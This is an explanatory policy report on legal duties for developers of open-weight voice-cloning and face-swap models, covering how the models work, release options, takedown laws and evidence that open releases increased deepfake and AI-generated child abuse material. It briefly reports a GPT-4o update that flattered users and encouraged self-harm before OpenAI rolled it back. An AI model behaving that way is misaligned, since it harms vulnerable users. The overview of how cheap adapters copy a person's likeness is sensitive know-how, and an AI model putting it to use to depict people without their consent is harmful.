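# Design-stage obligations on open releases of voice-cloning and face-swap models

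## What these models are and what happens once their weights are public

Voice-cloning models generate new speech in a person's voice from a recording of that person, and face-swap models replace the face in an image or video with another person's. People use these models to dub films and to give patients back a voice they have lost, but also to make fraudulent phone calls and intimate deepfakes, which are realistic sexual or nude depictions of identifiable people made without their consent. Many developers release such models with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine what a model produces, and run or alter the model on a private computer. Neither the developer nor the police can then watch how people use it. For that reason, some lawmakers have shifted their attention from the recordings and images to the model itself and the choices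 a developer makes before releasing it.

### From a short recording to new speech

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of three neural networks built at Google. The speaker encoder turns a few seconds of someone's speech into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that records what distinguishes that voice. A speech generator uses the embedding and a written text to produce a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in a sound at each pitch over time. A vocoder converts the spectrogram into audible sound. The Google team trained the encoder to verify speakers' identities from recordings of thousands of people, so it could also handle a voice that was absent from the training data.

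Newer systems keep this outline and often train the encoder together with the generator. *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, which the Chinese company NetEase Youdao released with open weights. During training, the encoder processes one recording of a speaker, and the generator has to reproduce a different recording of the same speaker from its text. The embedding is a single vector, condensed from the moment-by-moment output of a general speech-analysis network. The generator builds speech from small sound units, one after another, and the probability of each unit depends on the text, the embedding and the units already produced. A later stage, which produces the spectrogram, uses the reference recording again, both as a second embedding and as a stretch of sound to continue from. A user supplies a short clip and a text, which can be in different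 languages, and no further training takes place.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models that can clone a voice from a three-second recording. The team trained the models on more than five million hours of speech and published them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Only five of the ten variants clone voices. The others speak in preset voices or create a voice from a written description. Developers can therefore separate high-quality synthetic speech from the ability to copy a stranger's voice, at least at the moment of release.

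### Face swaps and adapters

Face-swap software takes identity from a source image and everything else (pose, expression, lighting, background) from a target image. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a design with one encoder and two decoders. The encoder learns features common to both people's faces, and each decoder learns to rebuild one person's face from those features. To make the swap, the operator passes the target image *t* through the shared encoder and then through the source person's decoder, which gives *D*ₛ(*E*(*t*)). Users of this design had to retrain it for every pair of people.

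Later models removed that step. In SimSwap, one of the systems in the survey by Li and colleagues, a face-recognition network condenses the source face into an identity vector, and a generator combines that vector with the target image. The vector serves the same purpose as the speaker embedding in voice cloning. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026) describes the same shift from models for one pair of people to general models, and extends face swapping from short clips to live video.

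General image generators produce a likeness differently. Most current ones are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image step by step, guided by a written prompt. The base model, the general model a developer first releases, may produce recognisable celebrities but has not learned what a private individual looks like. Someone else has to add that person by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains the usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which keeps the original weights frozen and trains only small extra matrices, whose effect is added to that of the original layers. The result is an adapter, a small file that works only with the base model. As few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer can be enough to make one. Video generators accept adapters too.

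This difference matters for any duty on developers, because the maker of a voice-cloning or face-swap model has built a tool that can copy anybody, while an image generator is a general tool that someone else may later adapt to depict a particular person.

### Lawful uses

All of these techniques have ordinary uses. For voice cloning, Wang and colleagues list video dubbing, audiobooks, accessibility tools and voice assistants. The voice company ElevenLabs also restores the voices of people who have lost them through illness or accident, which requires the same ability that a fraudster wants. For face swapping, Li and colleagues list entertainment, virtual avatars and privacy protection, since a swapped face can hide a person's identity. Architects, animators, teachers and advertisers use image generators.

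According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), open weights also let researchers with little money study and adapt models that cost a great deal to train, for example for minority languages, and let users keep sensitive data on their own devices. A hospital that wants to rebuild a patient's voice without sending recordings to an outside company has a reason to prefer open weights.

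### Hosted services and open weights

A hosted service, such as ElevenLabs, keeps the model on its own computers and sends users only the results. ElevenLabs customers must give contact and payment details before they clone a voice, according to the company's *An update on our preparation for elections*. Its *Safety* page says it blocks the cloning of celebrities and other high-risk voices, monitors use, bans serious violators and refers crimes to the police. The company can also trace a clip to the account that made it. In January 2024, after a fake recording of President Biden circulated, ElevenLabs banned the account responsible, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024).

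Companies with such powers do not always use them. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four took no basic steps against unauthorised cloning (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*). Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio with those four products, which had no technical check that the speaker had consented. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a worse failure involving images, in which users of Grok's hosted image editor were producing up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour in late December 2025.

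The operator of a hosted service can correct its mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version for everyone at once. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. Developers of open-weight models also have no user accounts to suspend or logs to inspect.

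### One release from developer to platform

Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, is the best-documented example of what happens to an open release. In 2022 the company began with a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version came out. The official open release followed in August. Until the weights were out, the developer could have changed the training data, tested the model for abuse or kept it in-house. Afterwards it could only publish better versions and hope that people would adopt them.

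Hosts, the next link in the chain, are sites that store and distribute models, such as Hugging Face or Civitai. A host can refuse an upload, require a login, hide a model from search or delete it. Modifiers download the base model from a host, fine-tune it or make adapters for it, and upload the results, which other modifiers alter in turn. An app maker may then wrap one of these variants in a website or phone app for people with no technical skill. App stores and payment companies can cut off the app maker, but they cannot stop a user who downloads the model directly from a host and runs it at home. At that point only the user can prevent misuse. Others see the finished image only when someone posts it on a platform, a site where people share images, videos or recordings, and the platform can take it down. Kamachee and colleagues regard developers and hosts as the bottlenecks of this chain,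 because there are few of them and everyone further along depends on them.

Removing a model from its host has often failed to end its circulation. Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database, but the site still lists a copy under another account, and Hawkins and colleagues report more than three million downloads of the model a month there. Civitai banned adapters of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Its users archived the files and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Microsoft (2025) published its speech model VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September, after finding that people had used the model in unintended ways, but a community backup was already online.

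Deletion is a real barrier to casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But it cannot remove files from private disks, and one private copy is enough to restart distribution.

### Filters and licence terms

Developers often release protections along with the weights. Stability AI supplied a user agreement, a licence and a filter that blocked sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues judge that none of these was a substantial obstacle. Such a filter is a separate program that checks the model's output. The operator runs it on a hosted service, but on a private computer the user controls it, and a user who wants the blocked images has no reason to leave it on.

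Licences have a similar weakness. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examines the OpenRAIL licences that Hugging Face promotes, which forbid, among other things, undeclared realistic depictions of people. Someone has to discover a breach before anyone can act on it, and private use leaves no public evidence. Even when a variant appears in public, the host must decide from its files and description whether its output would count as realistic. Nobody has to enforce the terms either. The publisher of one early face-swap tool on the code-sharing site GitHub told users not to abuse it, but had no obligation to follow this up. A licence does give hosts a ground for removing a model, and it gives clear rules to companies that intend to obey them. Of ten popular open video models that Kamachee and colleagues reviewed, only five had licences that mentioned non-consensual intimate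 imagery.

### Release options between closed and open

A developer's choice is wider than publishing everything or nothing. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, arranged the possibilities along a gradient from fully closed to fully open. The main options, with partial release added, leave the developer with these powers:

| Release option | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still do |
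|---|---|---|
| Closed | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted access | Results, through a website or programming interface | Screen requests, keep logs, suspend accounts, change or withdraw the model |
| Staged release | Access that widens over weeks or months | Study misuse and stop before the next stage |
| Gated download | The weights, after approval or agreement to terms | Turn applicants away, but not control copies afterwards |
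| Partial release | Some components or variants | Keep the missing parts in-house or behind a hosted service |
| Full open weights | All the weights, sometimes with code and training data | Publish updates, which users may ignore |

Gating gives developers limited control over who gets the weights. Solaiman observes that approved users can pass them on, and Hugging Face did not verify downloaders' contact details when Gorwa and Veale studied it in 2023. Staged release depends on keeping the weights secure until they are released, as the Stable Diffusion leak showed. It also seems to be rare, since the technical reports on the ten video models do not mention it. Partial release is the option most specific to voice cloning, where some developers have published a speech generator but withheld its speaker encoder.

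### What a design-stage obligation is

A design-stage obligation is a legal duty on those who build or release a model. It covers what the model can do or the terms of its release, and it applies before anyone has misused the model. A takedown duty, by contrast, applies to a particular image or recording that already exists. Someone who modifies a model and publishes an adapter is also releasing a model, so a design-stage duty can extend beyond the original developer.

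A design-stage obligation can require the developer to leave a capability out, for instance by training an image generator without sexual images. Every copy then lacks the capability, though fine-tuning can restore it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make this slow and expensive.

A design-stage obligation can require the developer to add a safeguard, such as a check that the speaker has consented or a block on certain voices. On a hosted service, these safeguards work as long as the operator maintains them. In an open release, only safeguards trained into the weights count, because the user can discard the rest.

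A design-stage obligation can require the developer to watermark the output with a hidden signal that a detector can find. A watermark does not prevent a cloned call or a fake video, though it may help a bank or a platform recognise one. Some developers already recommend watermarking. The *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), for example, advises anyone releasing a cloning model to document consent for the training data, define acceptable uses and consider watermarking. This advice is voluntary, and a developer who ignores it faces no consequences.

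Finally, a design-stage obligation can require the developer not to release the weights, which in practice usually means offering hosted access instead. Only this requirement lets the developer keep user accounts and logs and withdraw the model later. It also burdens lawful users the most, since researchers lose the chance to examine the model, and patients and clinics must send their recordings to whichever company runs it.

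## What takedown rules reach and what they miss

All of these requirements burden lawful users to some degree, so the case for them depends partly on how much abuse the law can already stop after it happens. The usual remedy is notice and takedown. A victim finds a fake image or recording online and sends the platform a notice with its address. A person or program at the platform checks the notice and removes the item. Often another user then reposts the file, there or elsewhere, and the victim has to start over.

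### Copyright notices

The oldest of the current procedures is section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. It protects a platform from damages for its users' copyright infringements only if the platform names an agent to receive notices, closes the accounts of repeat infringers and removes material "expeditiously" after a valid notice. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Platforms have no duty to search for infringements, so the owner ordinarily has to report every new copy.

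Deepfake victims often do not own the relevant copyright. The rights in a photograph usually belong to whoever took it, so a woman can use the DMCA against a fake made from her own selfie, but not against one made from a press photograph. An image generator with an adapter may produce a picture that copies no particular photograph. Copyright helps victims of voice cloning even less, because US copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it, and the statute expressly permits new recordings that imitate an old one.

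Where a copyright claim is available, though, it can be very effective. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright infringements and half under the platform's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 in the copyright group within 25 hours, and more than three weeks later it had removed none of the others. This was a small test on one platform, but legal risk is the most likely explanation for such a large difference. X could have owed damages for ignoring a copyright notice, and at that time no federal law penalised it for ignoring the other reports.

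### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

Congress created such a penalty in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Congressional Research Service explains that the Act makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images and also imposes duties on platforms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces those duties, and platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply. The Act covers both real photographs and deepfakes, and the victim does not have to own the copyright.

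A valid request must include a signature, enough information for the platform to locate the image, a brief good-faith statement that the image was not consensual, and contact details, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". A cropped or recoloured version may not count as identical, and a new fake of the same person always needs a new request. The FTC advises platforms to use hashing, according to the National Law Review, but the Act does not require it. Hashing reduces an image to a short code, which lets a platform recognise the image if someone uploads it again.

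The FTC has begun with warnings. In May 2026 it reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X and Reddit, of their duties. A week later it wrote to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. Violations can cost up to $53,088 each, but the FTC's letter was not a formal finding that the recipient had broken the law. The agency objected that these sites gave victims no way to request removal. Under this part of the Act, a nudify company that added a working request form could keep offering its tool.

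Victims can also complain to the FTC about a platform that misses the deadline, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. Neither the warnings nor the complaints channel provides a removal rate, so it is still hard to tell how often platforms meet the 48-hour limit.

### The European procedure

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online services generally since February 2024, covers more than intimate images. Anyone may notify a hosting service of content that is illegal under EU or national law, which can include fraudulent recordings as well as sexual images. The service must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but the Act sets no fixed deadline. Platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that national regulators have approved for their expertise.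 Fines can reach six per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The Act does not define what is illegal, so victims still depend on other law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes made without consent, but they have until June 2027 to do so.

European uploaders have more protection than American ones. Platforms must give them reasons for removing something, larger platforms must hear their complaints free of charge, and users can take disputes to an independent body. It is less clear whether the system for reporting content works well. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had made it needlessly difficult to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram.

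### The replica procedure in the NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591) would extend takedown to any unauthorised digital replica of a person's voice or appearance, sexual or not. A person whose cloned voice appeared on a video site would then have a federal takedown procedure that copyright law does not offer. The bill would separately create liability for certain tools.

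The notice resembles a copyright notice. The person depicted, or a rights holder, identifies the replica and its location and declares a good-faith belief that its use is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. The exceptions cover news reporting, documentaries, satire and parody, among other uses, but not sexually explicit replicas. The platform must remove the replica as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible".

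The bill's main addition is a duty to stop some re-uploads. A site that mainly carries users' material must take a digital fingerprint of the replica, such as a hash, and remove matching copies that users upload after it has processed the notice. This would spare victims much repeated work, but copies already on the site when the notice arrived need their own notices. The bill also requires a fingerprint to be effectively certain not to confuse one item with another. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel is enough to prevent a match. Some hashing methods tolerate small edits, but the more they tolerate, the greater the risk of a false match, and even they would miss a new fake from the same model. Search engines, app stores and cloud storage services have no duty to match fingerprints, even if they register to receive notices.

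A platform that follows the procedure is not liable, but one that makes no good-faith effort to do so risks fixed damages of up to $750,000 for each work. A right holder can also obtain a subpoena that compels the platform to identify the uploader, so a notice can be the first step towards a lawsuit.

The NO FAKES Act is not law, and the current bill is the fourth version in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, and reported an amended text on 24 June. Blackburn tried to pass it on the Senate floor on 30 September, but Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill will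 lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

| | DMCA section 512 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Digital Services Act | NO FAKES Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Copyright infringements | Intimate images, real or synthetic | Anything illegal under EU or national law | Unauthorised replicas of a voice or appearance |
| Time limit | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | No fixed limit | As soon as feasible |
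| Copies | A notice for each | Known identical copies | Generally a notice for each | Later uploads with a matching fingerprint |
| Uploader's remedy | Counter-notice, then restoration unless the owner sues | None in the Act | Reasons, internal complaint, independent dispute body | Notarised counter-notice, after which the platform may restore |

### Wrongful removals

Faster removal also means more mistakes, and the copyright system provides the longest record of them. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample from more than 100 million automated removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About one request in 25 targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own, and nearly 30 per cent were of questionable validity. These requests came from bulk senders working for the entertainment industry,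 and a person reporting a nude image of herself is much less likely to be mistaken. But the figures show how common errors can be when notices are very easy to send.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms a strong reason to remove images before checking whether they are lawful. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §223a*, a platform risks a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image but is safe from liability for removing a lawful one in good faith. The Act has no counter-notice process. This may be a reasonable trade-off for actual intimate images, since a wrongful removal usually does less damage than a few more days online. But people may use the removal form against other material, such as an embarrassing but lawful photograph, and a platform with 48 hours to decide may not look closely.

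The NO FAKES bill covers much more speech, including political satire, so errors matter more. It would make anyone who knowingly sends a false notice liable for at least $25,000, and it treats a failure to consider the exceptions in good faith as a knowing falsehood. But the same penalty applies to false counter-notices, which are harder to file than notices. An uploader must sign in front of a notary, give an address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform passes these details to the complainant, must wait at least 14 days before restoring the item, and can decline to restore it. An anonymous satirist who filed a counter-notice would therefore have to reveal her identity to the politician she mocked. Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Tell Congress* (2026) that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship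 instead of addressing the real privacy harms of replicas.

### Calls and private files

All of these procedures require an item that someone can find. A fraudster who clones a young woman's voice and telephones her father leaves nothing to take down, because the call is over in minutes, no platform stores it, and the father rarely has a recording. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies only to images. The NO FAKES bill covers voices, but only where someone makes the replica available to the public, which a call to one person does not do.

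Takedown rules can also miss images that are kept or shared privately. A teenager who makes intimate deepfakes of a classmate may keep them on his phone or share them in a closed group chat. The classmate may hear about the images but never see them, so she cannot tell a platform where they are. The TAKE IT DOWN Act excludes email, and the operator of an encrypted messaging service cannot see what its users send.

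Hashing can help a little earlier than a takedown notice can. StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets an adult create a hash of an intimate image on her own device and share only the hash with participating platforms, which can block the image before anyone posts it there. This helps when a former partner threatens to publish a picture, but it is much less useful against a deepfake because the victim needs a copy of the image to make the hash.

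### Prosecutions and closures

Police and prosecutors catch people who misuse models on private computers, including some whose material never appeared on a public site, because offenders leave other evidence. Advocates of upstream duties therefore overstate the problem when they argue, as they sometimes do, that nobody can police such misuse.

In fraud cases that evidence is often money. In November 2026 a Florida man received 47 months in prison for a scheme that defrauded investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency by impersonating a popular online streamer, partly with an AI imitation of his voice, according to the Justice Department's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). Phone calls can also leave a trail when there are enough of them. The fake Biden recording of January 2024 went to thousands of New Hampshire voters, and investigators traced it to a political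 consultant, Steve Kramer. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. A single call to one family, perhaps from abroad, leaves investigators much less evidence.

For images, prosecutors have used both the new Act and older law. James Strahler, the first person sentenced in a TAKE IT DOWN Act case, received 15 years in September 2026 (Cole, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026). His crimes also included threats of violence against numerous victims. Publishing an intimate deepfake of an adult carries at most two years under the Act, so his sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for deepfakes alone. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) describes a flurry of prosecutions by July 2026 and questions about some of the cases.

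The Act's criminal part applies to people who publish such images or threaten to. Making a deepfake of an adult and keeping it is not an offence under the Act. For child abuse material, possession is itself a crime. In Utah, a man was sentenced to five years in prison after officers found digitally altered images of children on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026). In the United Kingdom, a statute passed in 2025 made it a crime to create intimate deepfakes of adults. That removes a legal obstacle to prosecution, but officers still have to learn that the image exists.

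Police learn of offences more easily when the offender used a hosted service. People have been arrested for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and according to Techdirt, some of the arrests followed reports from X to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material. No company can send such a report about a person who runs an open-weight model at home, so police depend on a victim, an accomplice, a payment or a search made for some other reason. Convictions come only from cases that police discovered, so they cannot show how many people make such images undetected.

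Authorities and service companies can also close sites. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites in August 2024, and by June 2025 his office counted ten that had gone offline or become unreachable from California. In May 2025 the best-known site for sexual deepfakes of celebrities shut down after a company it relied on withdrew its service. These closures achieved at once what victims could not have achieved with thousands of separate notices, and they removed a marketplace where customers commissioned new videos. They worked because each site needed a public address and outside suppliers. Closing a site does not stop people who have already downloaded the videos, or who make their own with a model on a home computer, because they need neither.

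## How open releases changed the amount of abuse

A duty on developers could affect the people whom closures and takedown notices miss, but it reduces abuse only if open releases increase abuse. Abuse has clearly grown since 2022, but the share of that growth due to open weights is much harder to establish.

### What would show that a release raised abuse

The simplest evidence is timing. If the number of intimate deepfakes is steady and then rises sharply in the months after a developer releases a model, the release is a plausible cause. But image generators improve so quickly that other things will usually have changed in the same months.

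A researcher also has to ask what people would have done without the release. Suppose 10,000 people use a new open model to make intimate deepfakes, but 9,000 of them would otherwise have used a website or an older model. The release then added 1,000 offenders, which is its counterfactual effect. Researchers can't observe this effect directly, so they approximate it by, for example, comparing two similar models of which only one had open weights.

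Counting is difficult too. Nobody sees all the abuse, so a hotline's total depends on how much exists and on how much of it the hotline finds. If *A* is the number of abusive images in existence and *d* is the share that analysts find, the recorded number is *R* = *A* × *d*. The change from one year to the next is therefore

*R*₂ / *R*₁ = (*A*₂ / *A*₁) × (*d*₂ / *d*₁).

When the total amount of reported abuse doubles, abuse may have doubled, or detection may have doubled while abuse stayed the same. Totals from a single site are also hard to interpret, because a site with twice as many members will probably have more abusive uploads even if their behavior hasn't changed. Proportions are therefore often more informative than totals. A total can still be convincing evidence of more abuse if it rises far more than detection or membership could have.

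### Adapters of named people

The most detailed count of abusive models, as opposed to abusive images, comes from Hawkins and colleagues. They used Civitai's programming interface to collect data on every model whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity", after checking that the tag almost always meant a realistic model of an identifiable person. The researchers generated no images, since that would have meant making deepfakes. They found 34,439 models with the tag, uploaded between November 2022, when Civitai opened, and December 2024. Users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times. Four in five were LoRA adapters. Some of the people depicted were not widely known. More than 1,000 of the models carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

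Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, an image generator with open weights. They reached almost 2,400 a month by December. Flux produced better images than earlier open models, and users could add a new face to it with an adapter that took little compute to train.

To see which base models people were using, the team searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. They left out those with few downloads and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. Of these, 2,083 depicted an identifiable person, and 96 per cent of the people depicted were women. Seven per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants depicted a real person, compared with 29 per cent of the Flux variants. The proportion of newly uploaded Flux adapters on Civitai that depicted a real person kept rising, reaching 44.3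 per cent in December 2024. Flux adapters of real people were downloaded about 720,000 times on Civitai within months of the base model's release, almost as many times as the Stable Diffusion adapters in the sample had been over their whole lifetime.

Flux could explain the jump in August, but Civitai was also growing. Its users trained 446,000 adapters on the site in 2024, according to company figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite, and the count of celebrity models is not adjusted for this growth. The 44.3 per cent share is better evidence, because growth in membership alone would not have changed it.

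That share may be too high. The sample included only Civitai adapters with at least 250 downloads. Adapters uploaded in December had little time to reach that number, and those of famous people would have reached it more easily. The sample is also small, and its adapters of real people account for about a tenth as many downloads as the full set of celebrity models. Uploaders may have been more likely to put the base model's name in the title when the model was new. A few people can also affect the totals, since one user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models. So the evidence that Flux increased the supply of these adapters is fairly good, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

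Older open models were the most obvious substitute for Flux, and some people who made a Flux adapter would otherwise have made one for Stable Diffusion. This switching cannot explain all the Flux adapters, because the total for all base models also jumped in August. Hosted services were a weaker substitute because most of the well-known ones filtered sexual output.

Adapter counts also do not measure the number of abusive images. Some people who downloaded an adapter never used it, and others made pictures that were not sexual, but one adapter can produce any number of images. The study also could not include adapters that people kept or traded privately. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2 per cent "nude". These tags probably understate sexual use, since Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people and uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit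 terms. Nobody can extend the series on the same terms, because Civitai has since banned adapters of real people.

### Which open video models people use for explicit content

Video generators with open weights became good enough for realistic explicit content in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues studied which ones people used for it. They began with the ten families of general video models on Hugging Face that had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. Most of the more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups they looked at offered no way to count anything, and they settled on six Reddit forums, three of them for explicit content, as well as Civitai and a site that archives its material.

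On each site they searched for the name of every model and recorded the number of results. On Civitai they searched for models with the explicit-content filter off and again with it on, and treated the difference as explicit. For each model family they then calculated its share of the explicit results and its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means that the model had a larger share of the explicit material than of the rest. The four families that the team singled out had these shares, with the explicit share first, the other share second and the ratio in brackets:

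| Model family | Search results on Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40.1% and 15.8% (2.54) | 62.0% and 41.2% (1.50) | 94.1% and 90.6% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 45.5% and 24.0% (1.90) | 7.8% and 8.8% (0.89) | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% and 8.7% (0.70) | 15.9% and 23.7% (0.67) | 4.9% and 3.3% (1.48) |
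| LTX-Video | 0.5% and 10.9% (0.04) | 5.9% and 2.5% (2.33) | 1.0% and 6.1% (0.17) |

Wan is the only family with a ratio above 1 on all three measures. Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together account for about 86 per cent of the explicit results on Reddit. The evidence against HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video is much weaker, because each has a ratio above 1 on one measure and below 1 on the other two. Even for Wan, the figures for finished videos suggest popularity more than specialisation, because it accounts for 94 per cent of the explicit videos on Civitai and 91 per cent of the others.

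Search results are a rough proxy for use. One post can mention several models, and a person can make a thousand videos without posting any. Some of the search terms, such as "Wan" and "Cosmos", are ordinary words or names, which adds irrelevant results. The team searched only English-language sites and excluded videos made by animating AI-generated images, although these are a substantial fraction of AI videos online.

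A larger problem is that the study measured explicit content rather than abuse. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers did not search for intimate deepfakes. They assumed that a model's use for explicit content in general tracks its use for deepfakes of real people. That seems reasonable for realistic video models, and they saw no sign that any of them was used mainly for cartoons. But much explicit AI video does not depict real people.

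Market shares also cannot show that the total rose. If Alibaba had never released Wan, its users might have moved to another open model, and the percentages would still have added up to 100. The study is useful for identifying whose design choices matter most. A duty that changed the behaviour of two or three developers would cover most of the open video models that people use for explicit content. Kamachee and colleagues' comparison of Stable Diffusion versions trained with and without explicit images is better evidence of the effect of such choices.

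### Child abuse material found by analysts

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, search for child sexual abuse material, assess it against UK law and have it removed. The IWF's data on AI-generated material are among the most careful available, because a trained person has looked at every item. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the charity assessed 15,036 such images and videos over 2024 and 2025. It recorded 8,029 realistic items in 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024. The numbers of images and videos moved in opposite directions between the two years.

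| Period | Reports containing realistic AI material | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | No comparable figure | 6,310 | No comparable figure |

The measured increase depends heavily on whether reports or items are counted. Reports rose by 154 per cent from 2024 to 2025, but items rose by only 14 per cent, because the average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025. One large collection can move the annual figure for images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) uses the IWF's half-year figures to show that still images fell by about a third in 2025 and then rose again. No single open release explains this pattern. Changes in where the analysts looked, or a shift by offenders from images to video and back, would explain it better. Analysts did tell the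 IWF that they had seen offenders move from images to video, but the charity does not record this.

AI-generated images still made up only 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

The increase in video is much harder to explain by better detection. For detection alone to explain it, analysts would have had to become about 260 times better at finding AI-generated videos in a year when they found fewer AI-generated images. The number of these videos in circulation almost certainly rose very steeply.

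Open video models are the most likely explanation for the rise. According to the IWF, developers released several in 2025 that immediately became popular with offenders, which may have contributed to it. The analysts also describe offenders using powerful hardware and complicated workflows that can take months to learn, which suggests that many of them run models on their own computers. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) quotes online discussions in which one offender was surprised at "just how uncensored" the technology was and looked forward to editing and fine-tuning it. Such fine-tuning usually requires the model's weights.

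This evidence is still circumstantial. The charity does not record which model produced each video, and hosted video generators also improved greatly in 2025. Mainstream hosted services are an unlikely source of most of this material because they have strong reasons to block it, including the criminal law. But nudify sites are hosted services too, and by 2025 some could turn a photograph into a sexual video. If the operator had built such a site on an open model, a count that separated "hosted" from "open" tools would wrongly count its videos as hosted.

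Reports from victims provide another measure, which does not depend on where analysts look. Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets British children ask for the removal of sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked, against 397 in the whole of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The children cannot know which tool was used, so some of the fakes may come from ordinary editing software, and the increase may reflect wider awareness of the service. Still, each report comes from a child who knows about the image, so this count is closer to the harm than any count of models or search results.

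### Reports to the American clearing house

American figures appear to show a much larger increase. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the CyberTipline received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues cite the increase up to 2024 as part of the surge in abuse that followed the release of Stable Diffusion.

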